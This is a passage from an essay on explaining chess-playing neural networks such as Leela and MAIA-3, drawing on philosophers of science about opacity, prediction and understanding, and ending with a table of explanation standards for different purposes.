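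The difference between why a move is good and why the engine chose it is clearest when the engine makes a mistake. BT4 missed a mate and chose a pawn capture instead. The merits of the capture can't explain that choice, because the mate was better. An adequate explanation has to identify what caused BT4 to choose the capture.

An explanation of a choice can be useful even if it describes no particular part of the program. Daniel Dennett reported in the 1970s that a chess programmer had criticised a rival program because "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program amounted to a statement or rule that the queen should come out early, and the habit resulted from everything else the program did.

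The remark would fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ontic condition if we took it to describe a stored belief. It does better by Woodward's standard, because we can use it to predict roughly how the program would behave in many different openings. "Leela prefers safe play" may be similar. Sandmann and colleagues could change this preference by steering, but that does not show that the network stores it in one place.

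### Prediction without understanding

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2021) that a model can predict better but provide less understanding. She discusses models of the brain's motor and visual areas. Simple models relate the activity of brain cells to an arm movement, for example, in a way that scientists can follow. Artificial networks often predict the movement more accurately, which matters for controlling a robotic arm, but scientists learn less from them about what the cells are doing. She concludes that a simplified model can provide understanding even though parts of it are false.

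MAIA-3 fits this pattern. It predicts people's moves better than any readable set of rules has, but it is a second network that also needs explaining. The trade-off between readability and accuracy doesn't always hold, because the formula for the network that does addition is both readable and accurate. We don't yet know whether a chess network can be described in a similar way.

Claus Beisbart, who criticised Humphreys' definition of opacity as too narrow, proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise. By this definition, a short account of why Leela missed a mate would make it less opaque, even if the account predicted nothing else, while a perfect forecast of its moves would not. Beisbart and Tim Räz have also argued that our poor understanding of deep networks limits what we can learn from them about the world.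 The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines may have learned something about chess without understanding the network, but they could not check whether they had learned the idea that led it to those moves.

### A standard for each purpose

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what people want to do with it. Someone making a rough adjustment to a network needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. A guarantee has to allow for everything the explanation omits, so compact proofs become very weak when an explanation has gaps. Similarly, a chess coach can use an idea that played no part in the engine's choice, but a programmer who acts on a false cause may fix nothing.

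| Purpose | What the explanation has to do | Must it match the network's own steps? | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning chess | Give people ideas that lead to better moves in new positions | No | Compare players who studied the explanations with players who studied unrelated engine moves |
| Repairing a fault | Identify a change that corrects the fault and causes few new ones | Only where the change is made | Count the mistakes corrected and introduced on positions that played no part in choosing the change |
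| Certifying behaviour | Support a limit on errors that holds for every position in a stated range | As far as the guarantee relies on them | Prove the limit, assuming the worst about anything left unexplained |
| Scientific understanding | Describe the steps and predict what untried interventions will do | Yes, at the chosen level of detail | Find interventions on which rival explanations disagree, and carry them out |
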